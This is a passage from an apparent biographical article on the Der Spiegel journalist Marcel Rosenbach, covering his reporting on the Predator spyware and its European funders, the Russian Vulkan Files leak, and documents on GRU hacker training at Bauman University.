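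The article opens with the Greek reporter Thanasis Koukakis, who clicked on a link in an innocent-looking message in summer 2021. For ten weeks the attackers could see where he went, whom he talked to and what he was researching. The Greek data protection authority later identified 92 targets, most of them critics or opponents of the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, who denies being behind the attacks.

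The main finding was that the Intellexa Alliance, a group of mostly European companies, had sold such tools to authoritarian governments, and that some of its funding came from Germany. Tal Dilian, a former commander in the Israeli army, acquired the North Macedonian start-up that was developing Predator. A fund manager in Zossen, south of Berlin, lent the business tens of millions. The Plath Group of Hamburg, which supplies the German armed forces, bought 30 percent of two of Dilian's later partners, Nexa in France and AMES in Dubai. AMES later sold Predator to Egypt for 9.5 million euros and to Vietnam for 5.6 million.

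Part of the story concerns the effects of the Snowden disclosures, which Rosenbach had helped to publish. Nexa and AMES had made their money with Cerebro, a system for monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. After the disclosures, Google, WhatsApp and other providers encrypted their services, and Cerebro gradually lost its value because it could no longer read much of the traffic it intercepted. This gave Nexa and AMES a reason to move into spyware, which reads messages on the phone itself, where they have to be legible to the user.

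The evidence for the sales is strong because it comes largely from the companies' own papers and chats. French police had also tapped the phone of Stéphane Salies, a founder of Nexa. In one call in 2021, he told Plath's export lawyer about a request from a "super evil country", meaning the part of Libya under the warlord Khalifa Haftar. The lawyer first replied that the company did no business with countries under an arms embargo, but a few days later he described a way to route goods through the United Arab Emirates.

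It is less clear how much Plath's managers knew about the Predator sales. They held two of the four seats on Nexa's supervisory board and had to approve nearly all its large contracts. Becker and colleagues write that the managers "apparently" did nothing to stop the alliance, but their right to approve contracts does not prove that anyone submitted these ones to them. Plath announced in December 2020 that it had given up its shares.

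The customers included more than the "Despots and Dictators" in the article's headline. Amnesty International's statement on the findings, *Global*, lists Switzerland, Austria and Germany among the 25 countries that had bought the alliance's products. The five writers also acknowledge that such programs help the police catch serious criminals. Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, gives the article's most sweeping warning, that no mobile phone data is safe any longer. The writers themselves conclude more narrowly that European export controls look strict on paper but seem to stop very few deals.

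### Russian hackers

Maassen complained in 2014 that the Snowden disclosures gave the public a one-sided picture of the United States and Britain. Rosenbach's later work partly corrects this, because he and his colleagues also gained access to Russian documents.

The first set of documents came from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow defence contractor. An anonymous whistleblower angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave thousands of pages to the journalist Hannes Munzinger. According to paper trail media's *Vulkan Files*, the documents show how the company helped Russian intelligence agencies prepare cyberattacks, spread disinformation and monitor the internet. The investigation, which paper trail media and Der Spiegel led together, also linked Vulkan to the hacking groups Sandworm and Cozy Bear.

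Der Spiegel published its article on 30 March 2023 under 22 names. The byline, reproduced in Germán & Co's *News round-up, March 31, 2023* (2023), includes Munzinger, Hoppenstedt and the Panama Papers reporters Bastian Obermayer and Frederik Obermaier. The names are in alphabetical order, so Rosenbach's place near the end does not indicate how much he contributed. In 2013 he and Stark had themselves gone looking for the Snowden files, whereas the Vulkan documents reached the team through Munzinger.

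Three years later Rosenbach worked on another Russian leak, of about 2,000 internal documents from Bauman Moscow State Technical University. *Welcome to the GRU University* (Minisini, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used them to show how the university trains recruits, including hackers, for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Lucas Minisini of Le Monde and Szabolcs Panyi of the investigative website VSquare wrote the article with nine authors from Der Spiegel: Rosenbach, Nikolai Antoniadis, Alexander Chernyshev, Roman Höfner, Roman Lehberger, Fidelius Schmid, Thomas Schulz, Wolf Wiedmann-Schmidt and Anika Zeller. Six of the nine, including Rosenbach, had also worked on the Vulkan Files.

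The university has a "Department No. 4" that does not appear in its official structure. Every year the department assigns 10 to 15 students to GRU units before they finish their degrees. One 144-hour course covers password attacks, trojans and computer viruses, and at the end the students have to break into a test server. They also learn how the NSA and the CIA operate, and study the German armed forces more closely than any other foreign military except America's. One exam letter bears the name of Viktor Netyshko, who led the GRU unit that American prosecutors accused of hacking the Democratic Party in 2016.

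Course plans and staff files are good evidence of what a university teaches and to whom. Some of the article's other conclusions are more tentative. The reporters suggest that the GRU could be planning to send one student abroad under a false identity, because he changed his name from Ivan Makarov to Mark Fisher in 2024 and an earlier GRU agent had posed as a Brazilian. They could not determine whether one of the units that took graduates, based in Crimea, belongs to the GRU or only supports it. The university and the people in the article did not respond to their questions.

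### Current position

The article on Bauman University appeared on 7 May 2026 and is the latest dated evidence that Rosenbach works for Der Spiegel. Minisini and colleagues list him under the magazine's name but give no title, department or place of work. He was a staff writer according to the 2011 conference page, and Der Spiegel gave the equivalent rank, Redakteur, when it announced the award in December 2013. He may well still hold that rank, but he could have been promoted since.

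medium magazin gives an employer or a post for many of its jurors but identifies Rosenbach only by his prize. His recent subjects would suit a politics desk, a technology desk or an investigative team, and bylines as long as these often bring together people from several desks. His office may be in Berlin, where he and Stark were working when they approached Poitras in 2013, or at the magazine's headquarters in Hamburg.
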